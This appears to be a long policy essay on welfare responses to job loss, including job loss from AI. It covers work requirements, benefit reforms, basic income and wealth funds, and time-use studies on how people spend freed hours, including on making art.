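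The new Medicaid work requirement affects nearly 20 million people, or about 1 American in 17. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that supporters say it would stop people getting benefits they don't deserve and save $300 billion over a decade. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of laws for Congress, expects 5.3 million more people to be uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

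Many of the people who lose Medicaid cover under work requirements may already be working. When Arkansas tried such a requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost their cover within months. The health economist Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no rise in employment, and calculated that more than 95 per cent of the people affected already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Nebraska introduced the new federal requirement in May 2026, eight months early. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) finds the same pattern there, with people losing cover because they did not complete the process.

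As of late November 2026, states had until 11 December to decide whether to wait until July 2027 before removing anyone. About a dozen had said they would wait, while Iowa planned to start on 1 December. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes, but they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The same law widened the work rules for food assistance to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents of children aged 14 to 17. The number of recipients fell by 14 per cent, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office had predicted. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their own difficulty applying the rules.

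In 2025 Britain's Labour government introduced a bill to save £4.8 billion a year, mainly by making it harder to qualify for the personal independence payment, which helps disabled people with extra costs whether or not they work. Its own MPs forced it to abandon that part of the bill 90 minutes before a vote on 1 July. Forty-nine of them still rebelled, and the bill passed by 335 votes to 260, according to The Independent. The head of the Resolution Foundation said the concessions had removed any net saving in 2029/30.

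The rest became law in September 2025, according to the UK Parliament's page on the *Universal Credit Act 2025*. Since April 2026, most new claimants who are too ill to work have received an extra £217.26 a month on universal credit, about half the previous supplement. The Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, says people already receiving the higher rate keep it, and everyone's basic allowance is rising faster than prices until 2029/30.

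On 17 November 2026 a review led by the former minister Alan Milburn proposed ending universal credit and the disability payment for under-25s. Most would instead get an allowance tied to an agreed plan for work, training or education, and would lose it if they persistently refused to take part. A week later a second review recommended replacing the disability payment with a reformed benefit, still paid in cash (Department for Work and Pensions, *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system*, 2026). Andy Burnham's government plans to publish proposals in early 2027 and has tentatively scheduled a new unemployment insurance for 2028/29. In 2025 the proposed rate was £140.55 a week, or 19 per cent of average earnings, for perhaps six to twelve months.

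Germany replaced its basic income support, the Bürgergeld, on 1 July 2026. Job centres now prioritise finding people a job over further training and enforce stricter duties to cooperate, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Reform der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende tritt am 1. Juli 2026 in Kraft* (2026). Job centres can still choose training where it offers a better chance of lasting work, which might help a translator whose field has shrunk because of AI. The reform also sets new limits on savings and stricter rules for parents, according to RTL's *Bürgergeld ist Geschichte! Das ändert sich jetzt für Millionen Menschen* (2026).

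Népszava's *Bekeményít Németország* (2026) reports that German officials can now withdraw the whole payment from someone who abuses the system, but that the monthly amounts did not change in 2026. According to Schmitt-Roschmann's *Mehr Druck, mehr Sanktionen* (2026), the government first aimed for large savings but ended up mostly reorganising support. Claimants therefore have roughly as much money as before, but less freedom over how they use their time.

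### Why welfare states are hard to cut

The American political scientist Paul Pierson predicted much of this resistance. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) he studied Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who both came to power wanting to shrink the state but mostly left its big programmes in place. He argued that cuts are harder to pass than new benefits because they take a noticeable sum from people who know exactly what they have lost, and spread the savings thinly over taxpayers who hardly notice. For example, taking £4,000 a year from 500,000 people saves £2 billion, or about £60 for each of 34 million income-tax payers, who are unlikely to campaign for so little.

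Pierson also argued that benefits create groups that defend them, such as pensioners' organisations and the staff who run the programmes. Politicians who want cuts therefore hide them, delay them, or limit them to people who cannot yet object. The British government protected existing claimants and halved the payment for future ones. Congress passed the Medicaid rule in 2025 but set it to start in January 2027, two months after the midterm elections. The British revolt fits Pierson's account best, because a government with one of the largest majorities in modern times could not take money from disabled people who already received it.

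Pensions are the best evidence that taxpayers will support large numbers of people who do not work. Public spending on them across the OECD rose from about 6.5 per cent of national income in 2000 to more than 7.5 per cent by the end of the 2010s. Since 2011 British governments have, with one exception, raised the state pension each year by whichever is highest of price inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent. But they froze most working-age benefits in cash terms for four years from 2016.

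A pension is close to an unconditional income, since recipients can spend their days painting without having to justify it. If governments wanted to turn gains from AI into free time, lowering the pension age would probably meet less opposition than payments to young people. Many governments have instead been raising the pension age because people are living longer.

Unemployment benefits have been much less secure. The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme answered Pierson in 2003 with data on 18 countries from 1975 to 1995, and found large cuts in unemployment, sickness and accident insurance, with some of the deepest in Britain. Thatcher's government had abolished the earnings-related part of unemployment benefit in 1982, and later governments raised the remaining benefit no faster than prices. The Resolution Foundation shows that the main benefit fell from 24 to 14 per cent of average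 earnings over four decades.

Most of that fall did not require a vote. If wages grow 1.35 per cent a year faster than prices for 40 years, a benefit linked to prices drops from 24 per cent of earnings to 14 per cent, though it still buys the same amount. If AI made the pay of people still in work grow by 3 per cent a year after inflation, a price-linked benefit would lose half its value relative to wages in about 23 years. Claimants could buy the same goods as before, or more if AI made those goods cheaper, but they would struggle to compete for housing with people whose pay had doubled.

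Pierson's thesis therefore fits pensions and disability payments better than support for the healthy unemployed. AI could change this by putting professionals out of work. Two million dismissed lawyers, accountants and programmers would vote, organise and know journalists, so they might defend their benefits better than factory workers in small towns did.

### The emergency schemes of 2020 and 2021

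When governments closed workplaces in the pandemic, they gave people without work much more support than before. Britain had no earnings-related benefit, so it created a furlough scheme that paid 80 per cent of employees' wages, up to £2,500 a month, from March 2020 to September 2021, at a cost of about £70 billion. It also raised universal credit by £20 a week for 18 months.

The United States added $600 a week to unemployment insurance until the end of July 2020. A shop assistant who had earned $500 a week and was entitled to $250 from her state would have received $850. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had earned. Congress also extended payments to the self-employed, including many musicians and actors whom ordinary insurance excluded, and sent cheques to most households.

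Germany expanded short-time work, an older scheme similar to Tabarrok's three-day week. An employer cuts hours instead of staff, and the state pays 60 per cent of the net wages each worker loses, or more for parents. Someone who usually takes home €2,000 and moves to half time receives €1,000 from the employer and €600 from the state, so they lose a fifth of their income but work half the hours. Almost six million people were on the scheme in April 2020. The OECD (2026) notes in its latest employment survey that such schemes encouraged firms to keep their staff.

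These programmes are the strongest evidence against the view that governments will abandon people who lose their work. Parties of the left and right supported them, and governments introduced them within weeks. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The workers were clearly not to blame, people lost work in most regions and occupations at once, and governments could borrow cheaply for what they expected to be a short emergency.

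Politicians ended the schemes as soon as they thought people could go back to work. About half of American states stopped some of the extra payments before they were due to expire in September 2021, mostly under Republican governors who argued that the payments were keeping people at home. Congress also let a larger child tax credit lapse at the end of that year. The credit had paid up to $300 a month per child, even to parents with no earnings. Several senators, including the Democrat Joe Manchin, wanted a work requirement. By the official measure that counts such payments, child poverty rose from 5.2 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022.

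Displacement by AI could resemble either the pandemic or the loss of factory jobs. If AI removed a tenth of office jobs in one year, voters would know someone affected and governments would probably act as they did in 2020. A loss of 1 per cent a year, concentrated in a few occupations and among people leaving university, might draw no more help than the closure of furniture factories did. So far the change appears slow. Unemployment in the OECD was 4.9 per cent in May 2026, and the OECD considers AI to have played a limited part in young jobseekers' difficulties. Governments that have tightened benefits since 2025 did so while jobs were plentiful, when voters have most reason to think that anyone can find one.

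### Basic income, public wealth funds and taxes on AI

A universal basic income would give every adult a regular payment with no means test and no conditions. A painter would not have to prove that he was looking for work, and he would keep the payment when he sold a picture. Because everyone would receive it, it should also gain the broad support that protects pensions. Experiments can partly show what recipients do with their time.

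The main objection is cost. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of all federal revenue in 2025. The net cost is smaller, because most people would pay some of it back. Suppose the government financed the $12,000 a year with an extra 20 per cent tax on all income:

| Other income | Basic income | Extra tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
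| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 |
| $120,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |

The scheme would mostly move money from people above $60,000 to people below it. It would also lower the reward for an extra hour's work by a fifth, so people who gained from the scheme would have reason to work less both because they had more money and because each extra hour earned them less. People who want more free time might welcome that, but the tax would raise less if many people worked less. The $12,000 payment is also below the official American poverty line for one person. A government that abolished existing benefits to pay for a basic income could leave disabled people and parents worse off.

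A public wealth fund would not rely on wages, because it would give the public a share in the companies that profit from machines, as Solow's fully automated economy would require. Alaska has invested part of its oil income since 1976 and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. It has lasted more than forty years in a conservative state, which supports the idea that universal payments are hard to abolish. They are easier to reduce, as Governor Bill Walker did in 2016 when he halved the dividend because oil income had fallen.

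A fund that paid a living income would have to be enormous. If it paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, it would need about $81 trillion to give every American adult $1,000 a month, more than the whole American stock market was worth at the end of 2025. Norway, a smaller country, has an oil fund worth about $2 trillion. Spending 3 per cent of that a year comes to around $10,700 for each Norwegian, though the government puts the money into its ordinary budget. Norway took decades to build the fund from oil that the state already controlled.

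Some heads of AI companies have proposed taxing their own industry. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI firms might pay about 3 per cent of their revenue to the government. A firm with $100 billion in sales would then pay $3 billion, or about $11 for each American adult. In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a larger scheme with a wealth fund. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year, landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of the value of their land, and the fund would pay every adult an equal amount.

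Taxes on the profits of AI firms would raise little if the firms compete hard, because they would pass most of the gain from AI on to customers through low prices. The gain would then go to banks and insurers that use AI, as higher profits, or to consumers, as cheaper goods, and a government would need general taxes on profits and spending to collect a share of it. A tax on AI use would also discourage the automation that was supposed to free people's time.

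Switzerland is the only country to have held a national vote on basic income. On 5 June 2016 almost 77 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to put one into the constitution. The proposal left the amount to parliament, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children. The government estimated the cost at 208 billion francs a year. It thought that redirecting wages and existing benefits would cover all but about 25 billion of that, and it warned that many low-paid people would stop working. The defeat was so large partly because the suggested payment was more than many part-timers earned. Swiss unemployment was also low, so few voters needed the money.

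In the European Social Survey of 2016, support for a basic income ranged from about a third of people in Norway and Switzerland to about four fifths in Lithuania, and was generally higher in countries with weaker welfare states. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 54 per cent of Americans opposed a payment of $1,000 a month for all adults and 45 per cent favoured it, though two thirds of people under 30 were in favour.

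People are not much more generous when the question mentions AI, at least in the United States. In a 2019 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 43 per cent of Americans supported a basic income for workers displaced by AI, compared with about three quarters of people in Britain and Canada. British governments went on to cut benefits despite this support, so polls may be a poor guide to what voters will pay for. No country has since introduced a permanent national basic income, although Ireland pays one to a limited number of artists. By 2024 Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota had barred their local governments from running guaranteed-income schemes. All of these surveys were taken before ChatGPT was released, when losing an office job to a machine was still hypothetical for most respondents.

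## What people do when they are given more free time

If software saves the insurance clerk time, her employer might give her Fridays off at the same pay. People who already work four days are a poor guide to how she would spend them, because many chose a short week for a reason, such as a baby or a bad back. Better evidence comes from events outside people's control that changed their hours, such as a new law, an employer's experiment, a recession or a lottery win. Most studies of these events find that people first rest, do housework and watch television.

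### Shorter legal weeks in Japan, South Korea and France

Between 1988 and 1997, Japan gradually cut its standard week, the number of hours beyond which employers must pay overtime, from 48 hours to 40. South Korea cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40, starting with the largest employers in 2004 and reaching those with 20 staff by 2008. Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh (2011), in *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time*, studied these two countries because they knew of no others with large time-diary surveys from shortly before and after such a law. The Japanese surveys covered about 175,000 to 190,000 people each. The Korean surveys shrank from about 40,000 diaries in 1999 to 20,000 in 2009.

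After adjusting for age and education, Lee and colleagues found that the average adult in both Japan and Korea, employed or not, did about 18 minutes less paid work a day, or about two hours less a week. Much of the drop came on Saturdays, when Korean men worked almost two hours less. The table compares Japan in 1991 with the average of its next three surveys, and Korea in 1999 with 2009.

| Change in minutes a day | Japan | South Korea |
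|---|---|---|
| Paid work, study and commuting | −18 | −18 |
| Home production | +1 | −12 |
| Sleep, meals and personal care | +6 | +44 |
| Leisure | +11 | −13 |

About 60 per cent of the time freed in Japan went to leisure, mostly television, which rose by about eight minutes a day. In Korea leisure fell. Time spent on personal care rose by far more than the time the law had freed, but Koreans slept only three minutes longer, and most of the rest of the increase went to washing, grooming, snacks and drinks. A free Saturday seems unlikely to explain so much extra washing. The Korean survey expanded its list of activities from 125 to 144 over the decade, so some of the change may come from how it classified them.

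The Japanese result has problems too. Daily leisure there was already growing by about two minutes a year between 1976 and 1991, so some of the later gain might have happened without the law. Unemployment also rose, from 2.8 per cent in 1986 to 5 per cent in 2001, so some of the fall in working hours may have come from people losing their jobs. Lee and colleagues think the rise in unemployment matters little, and the Korean evidence supports them, since paid work fell there while unemployment was falling.

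Lee and colleagues conclude that people do not spend extra free time on housework. That holds for the whole population but perhaps not for the workers whose hours fell. *A gift of time* (Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh, 2013), a companion study of those workers, found that they used the freed time for leisure in Japan but partly for home production in Korea. Both Korean findings can be true if a man who no longer works on Saturdays takes over some of the laundry and his wife does less of it.

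No comparable diaries exist for France, but in late 2000 and early 2001 the labour ministry surveyed about 1,600 people whose employers had moved to a 35-hour week at least a year earlier. Some 59 per cent said their daily lives had improved, 13 per cent said they had got worse and 28 per cent saw no change. People mostly described resting, seeing more of their children, and doing chores on weekdays that they used to leave for the weekend. Women in managerial jobs were among the most satisfied, while unskilled women were among the least, partly because their employers had often gained the right to vary their hours in return for the shorter week.

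The surveyed firms had adopted the shorter week early, many with government subsidies, so their staff may have got better terms than staff at firms that switched after them. The economists Henry Saffer and Karine Lamiraud later used French data to test whether the law had led people to socialize more. They found that it had cut working hours but had not increased the time people spent with others.

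### A day off at full pay

The four-day-week trials come closest to what AI optimists promise, because employers had to cut hours without cutting pay. The campaign group 4 Day Week Global began running them in 2022. The week had to be at least four hours shorter, and 82 per cent of employers gave a full day off. For about eight weeks beforehand, employers looked for ways to save time, such as dropping unnecessary meetings, so that staff could produce as much as before.

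*Does work time reduction improve workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2023), an early analysis of 2,134 employees at 123 organisations, compared people's answers before the trial and six months later. Average hours fell from 39.1 a week to 34.5, a drop of 4.6 hours, or little more than half of an eight-hour day. About 31 per cent of employees cut their week by eight hours or more, while 24 per cent did not cut it at all. Burnout fell from 2.77 to 2.35 on a five-point scale, and job satisfaction, mood and health improved, with the largest gains among people whose hours fell most.

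The final version of the study, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. Fan told Scientific American (*The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*) that the researchers had worried people would rush to finish their work and feel worse, but stress fell.

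The trials did not assign employers at random. HealthDay reports that the companies were already interested in a four-day week and may have treated their staff better than most. According to Gizmodo, the researchers compared participants with similar workers on a normal week, which rules out some other explanations, such as a general recovery after the pandemic. But employees who hope to keep the four-day week also have a reason to report that the trial went well. The evidence on output is thinner. In the British trial of 2022, revenue rose by about 1.4 per cent on average at the 23 organisations that supplied usable figures, but the organisers had no comparison group for revenue.

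A few randomised trials also suggest that shorter hours improve health. Fan and colleagues cite a 2005 trial in 33 Swedish workplaces, which cut hours by a quarter on full pay and improved sleep and stress. Participants' total work, paid and unpaid, also fell, so they did not spend all the freed time on housework. A review of such studies, *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, found better work-life balance in all 11 that measured it and significant gains in general health in 7 of 12.

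Feeling better is different from doing something new, and for that we need diaries. Femma, a Belgian women's organisation, gave its staff a 30-hour week on full pay for the whole of 2019. de Vooght, Lievens and colleagues (2023), in *Action Research Report 30-hour working week*, had them keep seven-day diaries twice in 2018 and twice in 2019. These are the weekly averages for staff who had been on the full 36 hours:

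| Hours and minutes a week | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 34:03 | 29:08 | −4:55 |
| Work travel | 8:30 | 5:52 | −2:38 |
| Housework, chores and shopping | 10:38 | 13:18 | +2:40 |
| Child care | 7:13 | 7:41 | +0:28 |
| Sleep, meals and personal care | 72:21 | 73:55 | +1:34 |
| Leisure and media | 18:12 | 19:32 | +1:20 |
| Social contacts, volunteering and helping others | 9:06 | 9:29 | +0:23 |
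| Everything else | 7:47 | 8:53 | +1:06 |

A six-hour cut in contracted working hours freed seven and a half hours, because most people took a whole day off and avoided a commute. They spent more than 40 per cent of that time on housework and child care, and 18 per cent on leisure and media, or 23 per cent including social contacts and volunteering.

Before the change, 83 per cent of those whose hours would be cut wanted more time for personal relaxation, and afterwards 43 per cent felt they had got it. For sport the figures were 70 and 34 per cent. Only a quarter wanted to spend more time on housework, but slightly more than a quarter did. One woman had planned to sing more, read, volunteer, rest and be there for her son, but could not fit it all into one extra day. In interviews with the staff, Mullens and Glorieux found that some women came to treat unhurried housework as time for themselves.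 Others could not do what they had planned because their families' and friends' schedules had not changed.

The staff were still glad of the extra time. Their score for general time pressure fell from about 55 to 45 out of 100, and they spent an hour and 47 minutes less a week on paid work, housework and care combined. But scores had already begun to improve slightly before the shorter week started, perhaps because people were looking forward to it.

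The diaries come from a few dozen people and vary a lot from year to year. Staff on the shortest contracts mostly received a pay rise instead of time off, yet they recorded over three hours more sleep and rest a week in 2019, and two hours less leisure. So the 80-minute rise in leisure among the full-timers could easily be partly chance. All but one of the staff were also women, who do more of the housework in most homes. When Copenhagen Business School researchers asked employees at four Danish companies about their extra day off, men mentioned activities centred on themselves more often than women did. The Belgian share is therefore probably lower than it would be for the whole workforce, though it resembles what happened at Kellogg's in the 1930s, where more than half of the women used the time mainly for home duties.

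### Time off without a wage

People who lose their jobs gain much more time than any of these employees. When the American economy shrank after 2007, some states lost many more hours of work than others. Aguiar, Hurst and the economist Loukas Karabarbounis used that variation and the American diaries to see how people spent the lost hours. In their paper published in 2013, about 30 per cent went to home production, about 50 per cent to leisure and between 2 and 6 per cent to looking for a job. The researchers counted sleep as leisure, and sleep and television made up most of the increase in leisure. According to Lee and colleagues, the 2011 working paper found that the time was split roughly equally between home production, personal care and leisure. Leisure's share is about a third when sleep is left out.

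Some of that housework replaced things people could no longer afford, such as restaurant meals or a plumber. Earlier research on ordinary ups and downs in employment, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that people spent a disproportionate share of their lost work hours on home production. People whose hours were cut by automation but who kept their full pay would have less reason to cook every meal.

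The best-known study of enforced free time comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in 1931 and 1932, when nobody had a job in about three quarters of its 478 families. The villagers had more time to read, and the workers' library had stopped charging for loans, but the number of loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. The people who still borrowed took out fewer books each. Men stood about in the street and struggled to account for their days, while women, who still had households to run on very little money, kept busy.

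Poverty explains at least part of what researchers saw in Marienthal, which many people cite as proof that free time is bad for workers. The researchers sorted families by mood, and mood followed income closely. Families they called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, counting children as a fraction of one. Resigned families had 30, families in despair 25 and apathetic ones 19. Villagers could also lose their benefit for taking even casual work. The study is therefore much better evidence about losing a job without adequate support than about a three-day week on full pay.

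### Time bought with money

Lottery winners are almost the reverse case, since they get money and can choose whether to work less. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote surveyed about 500 people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s, and compared winners of large prizes with people who had won little. For every extra $100 a year in prize money, winners earned about $11 less from work. By that estimate, someone who earns $25 an hour and wins $20,000 a year would give up $2,200 of pay a year by working 88 fewer hours, or less than two hours a week.

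Swedish winners responded even less. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) linked lottery records to tax records and found that winning a million kronor reduced yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor. In a separate survey by the sociologists Bengt Furåker and Anna Hedenus, most winners had kept working exactly as before. These studies measure how much people cut back on work but provide little evidence of how they use the free time. Many prizes were too small to live on, so the studies also can't show what people would do if they had enough money to stop working.

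*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports on a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000 $50 a month. The $1,000 payments raised household incomes by about 40 per cent at the start, with no conditions on how people spent the money or their time.

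People who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than those who received $50, or about 50 to 100 hours a year. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on any other activity. The quality of their jobs did not clearly improve, and they got little extra education, except perhaps the youngest.

This is the strongest evidence here that extra income leads people to take some more leisure, because a lottery decided who got the money. But the increase was small, and people knew the $1,000 a month would stop after three years. Few people would leave a job they might need again in year four. A permanent income, or a shorter week that everyone worked, might change their habits much more.

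### Weekends, retirement and television

Americans aged 15 and over had 5.2 hours of leisure and sport a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which interviewed about 6,100 people. They watched television for 2.6 of those hours. They spent 37 minutes a day on games and leisure computer use, up from 25 in 2015, and 35 minutes socialising, down from 41. They spent about 20 minutes on sport and exercise and 16 minutes reading. A government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks that autumn, which could have shifted the figures slightly.

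Hobbies barely appear in these averages. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, subtracting television, games, computer use, reading and relaxing from the total for relaxing and leisure leaves about six minutes a day for everything else, including listening to music and all arts and crafts. People who do a craft spend about two hours on it that day, according to the bureau's *Baubles, bangles, and beads* (2026), so the average is low mainly because few people do one on any given day.

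Weekends give a rough idea of how people would use an extra free day. On Saturdays, Sundays and holidays, Americans worked and studied an average of 3.5 hours less than on a weekday and had 1.9 hours more leisure. They slept nearly an hour more and did 23 more minutes of housework. They spent half of the extra leisure watching television, and their time socialising rose from 26 minutes to 55.

In their sixties, many people get a free day every day. The next comparison is between two age groups in the same year:

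| Hours a day, 2025 | Aged 55 to 64 | Aged 65 to 74 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and work travel | 3.83 | 1.14 | −2.69 |
| Household activities and shopping | 2.93 | 3.62 | +0.69 |
| All leisure and sport | 5.21 | 6.90 | +1.69 |
| of which television | 3.06 | 4.20 | +1.14 |
| of which reading | 0.21 | 0.46 | +0.25 |
| of which socialising | 0.66 | 0.55 | −0.11 |

The older group had about 19 more hours a week away from work, which is more than optimists expect a three-day week to provide. About 63 per cent of that time went to leisure, and two thirds of the added leisure went to television. Reading rose from 13 minutes a day to 28.

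Some people in the younger group have already retired and some in the older group still work, so the table does not isolate the effect of retiring. The two groups also grew up at different times, and illness may keep some older people at home. A fairer test would follow the same people through retirement. Still, people aged 65 to 74 watch more than four hours of television a day on average, and most of them have no job to tire them.

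The difference in socialising between weekends and retirement may arise because most friends are free on a Saturday, while a retired man's friends may still be at work. This fits Alesina and colleagues' point about taking time off together. If each firm arranged a shorter week separately, people might therefore watch more television and spend less time with others than if the whole country adopted one.

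### How much of a freed hour becomes leisure

The results give a range for the share of freed time that people turn into leisure:

| Case | Time freed | Share that became leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian 30-hour week | 7.5 hours a week | 23%, including social contacts and volunteering |
| American recession | varied by state | about a third |
| American weekends against weekdays | 3.5 hours a day | 53% |
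| Shorter legal week in Japan | 2 hours a week | 60% |
| Americans of 65 to 74 against those of 55 to 64 | 2.7 hours a day | 63% |

The table leaves out Korea because recorded leisure there fell after the law changed, and the drop seems more likely to come from how the survey classified activities than from the shorter week.

A reasonable estimate is that people spend a quarter to three fifths of freed time on leisure, or 15 to 36 minutes of every hour. For people of working age, the best single guess seems to be about 40 per cent. The Belgian share comes from women with more housework than average, and the retirement figure from people whose children have mostly left home. At that rate, someone who gains a free eight-hour day each week would have a little over three more hours of leisure, though it could be anywhere from two to almost five.

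Television took half to two thirds of the extra leisure in the three cases where it was measured: Japan, American weekends and retirement. All other leisure, including sport, games, time with friends, reading and any art, took only about 10 to 16 minutes of each freed hour.

### Tired people and scattered hours

Many people who hope for more art will object that these figures describe tired people with little free time. They will say that a clerk watches television after work because she is exhausted, that an extra hour on a Tuesday is too short to start a painting, and that a rested person with three free days in a row might behave quite differently.

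When the clocks go back in autumn, people spend a disproportionate share of the extra hour on personal care, mostly sleep, according to a study by Hamermesh cited by Lee and colleagues. People can catch up on only so much sleep, so further free hours have to go to something else. The Belgian staff also thought it mattered how their free time was arranged. Of 39 who described their schedule, 21 took four days of seven and a half hours and only three chose five days of six. One woman explained that if she was due to stop early but had unfinished work, she would probably carry on and never take the free hours, whereas colleagues respected a whole Friday off.

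The length of the experiments matters too. The four-day-week trials lasted six months, Femma's scheme a year and the American payments three years. De Vooght and colleagues point out that people probably do not make long commitments for a single year. Learning the cello takes far longer, and someone who must return to a 36-hour week when the year ends has little reason to begin. Keynes also expected people to need practice before they could use leisure well.

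The American figures also hint that tiredness plays a part. In 2025, part-time workers had 54 minutes more leisure a day than full-time workers, and television made up only about a third of the difference. But games and computers made up another third, and many part-time workers are students, who would watch less television anyway.

The main problem for the objection is how retired people spend their time. Their free time is permanent and comes in long, unbroken stretches, and most of them get enough sleep, yet they fill most of their extra leisure with television. A defender of the objection can reply that forty years of tired evenings formed those habits, and that people who had always worked three days a week would reach 65 with different ones. That is possible, but no existing study can test it, because no country has yet had a generation that worked three days a week all their working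 lives.

Education may matter as much as rest. American college graduates over 25 have 4.6 hours of leisure a day, compared with 5.7 for people who left education after high school. Yet they read for 23 minutes a day rather than 11, and watch 2.2 hours of television rather than 3.4. Russell thought people would need an education that prepared them for idleness. These figures fit his view, though graduates also earn more and tend to have less physically tiring jobs.

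The objection is therefore stronger about how people use their leisure than about how much of it they get. Parents would still have to feed children and clean floors, so a longer weekend would not push the leisure share close to 100 per cent unless machines also took over the chores. How people would use that leisure depends partly on what else is available. Between 2015 and 2025, Americans increased their time on games and computers by 12 minutes a day, and that increase alone is twice the time they now spend on all the unlisted hobbies together.

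## When free time turns into making art

Three extra hours of leisure a week would be enough for a choir rehearsal or a pottery class. Many people say they would take up an activity like these if work left them the time, and the effect of shorter hours on art-making depends partly on whether they are right. If something else stops them, such as never having learned to play an instrument, they may mostly watch more television.

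### How many people make art

More than half of American adults make art at some point in a year, but very few do so on any given day. According to the National Endowment for the Arts' *Who Is Personally Creating or Performing Art?* (2024), 52 per cent made or performed art in the year to July 2022. The survey defined art broadly. Dancing, including at weddings, was the most common activity (22 per cent), followed by singing, including alone (20 per cent). About 11 per cent played an instrument and 7 per cent did creative writing.

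In mid-2024, 16.3 per cent of American adults said they had created, practised or performed art in the previous month, according to SC Arts Hub's *New findings on arts engagement and social connectedness*. Bone, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Phenotyping of Arts Engagement*, analysed time diaries that 236,270 Americans kept between 2003 and 2023. Only 5 per cent had done anything connected with the arts on the day they recorded, including listening to music or visiting a museum. About 2 per cent had danced, performed, written or made something, and they spent just over two hours on it.

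The daily and monthly figures are consistent. On a typical day 1.7 per cent of Americans do arts and crafts. If everyone who does arts and crafts did so one day a week, 12 per cent of Americans would have the hobby.

In England, 19 per cent of people made art and 19 per cent did crafts in 2023/24, up from 14 and 15 per cent a year earlier, according to Creative PEC, a research centre for the creative industries. Some of that rise is recovery from the pandemic. The *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) from DCMS, the culture ministry, gives a much higher headline figure for England, 84 per cent, because it also counts reading a magazine and going to the cinema.

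In the yearly American figures, 37 per cent of adults who had not finished high school had made or performed art, compared with 64 per cent of those with a master's degree or more. Yet Bone and colleagues found that on an average day people took part at similar rates across income and education levels. Someone who made one pot on holiday is counted the same in a yearly figure as someone who makes pots every evening, and graduates may have tried more things. The daily figures also include listening to recorded music, which could hide a gap in who makes it.

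### About 1 per cent of leisure

The average time Americans spend on an activity is the share of people who do it on a typical day multiplied by the minutes they spend on it. The figures below are for people aged 15 and over in 2022–23, from the National Endowment for the Arts' *How Much Time Do Americans Spend on Arts Activities?* (2024):

| Activity | People doing it on a typical day | Minutes spent by those people | Average minutes for everyone |
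|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and crafts as a hobby | 1.7% | 141 | 2.4 |
| Writing for personal interest | 0.5% | 83 | 0.4 |
| Dancing | 0.2% | 128 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.1 |

Creative hobbies take up about 1 per cent of the 310 minutes a day of leisure and sport in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, or roughly 3 minutes a day and 21 minutes a week. Arts Midwest, an arts organisation, calculated a similar figure of 3.3 minutes a day for nine Midwestern states.

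The total leaves out music because the diaries put listening and playing in one category. That category averages another 1.8 minutes a day and would raise the share to 1.6 per cent. Most of it is probably listening, and *A comparison of transient experiential wellbeing across health enhancing behaviours* makes the same assumption. The diaries also miss some art because people report only one main activity at a time, so a woman who knits in front of the television may report only the television. On the other hand, the survey's coders count making a TikTok video as arts and crafts. A share of 2 per cent would be a generous upper limit.

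The share of people doing arts and crafts on a typical day rose from 1.0 per cent in 2009–11 to 1.7 per cent in 2022–23, and the share writing for pleasure rose from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. American working hours barely changed over that period, so people evidently found the time without a shorter week. Phone videos may account for some of the growth.

### What people say stops them

People who have hobbies and people who take no part in the arts give different reasons for not doing more. CivicScience, an American polling company, asked why people didn't spend as much time on hobbies as they would like. The most common reason was family responsibilities, followed by work, although the youngest adults most often blamed a lack of motivation. The question covered all hobbies, not only artistic ones.

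The English survey asked people who had done nothing connected with the arts all year, not even reading a book or seeing a film at a cinema, why they hadn't. The most common answer was "no reason in particular" (28 per cent), followed by cost (25 per cent). Among those who said they were not interested, half gave no further explanation and 26 per cent said they lacked artistic skills. These answers suggest that few of them want to make art but lack the time.

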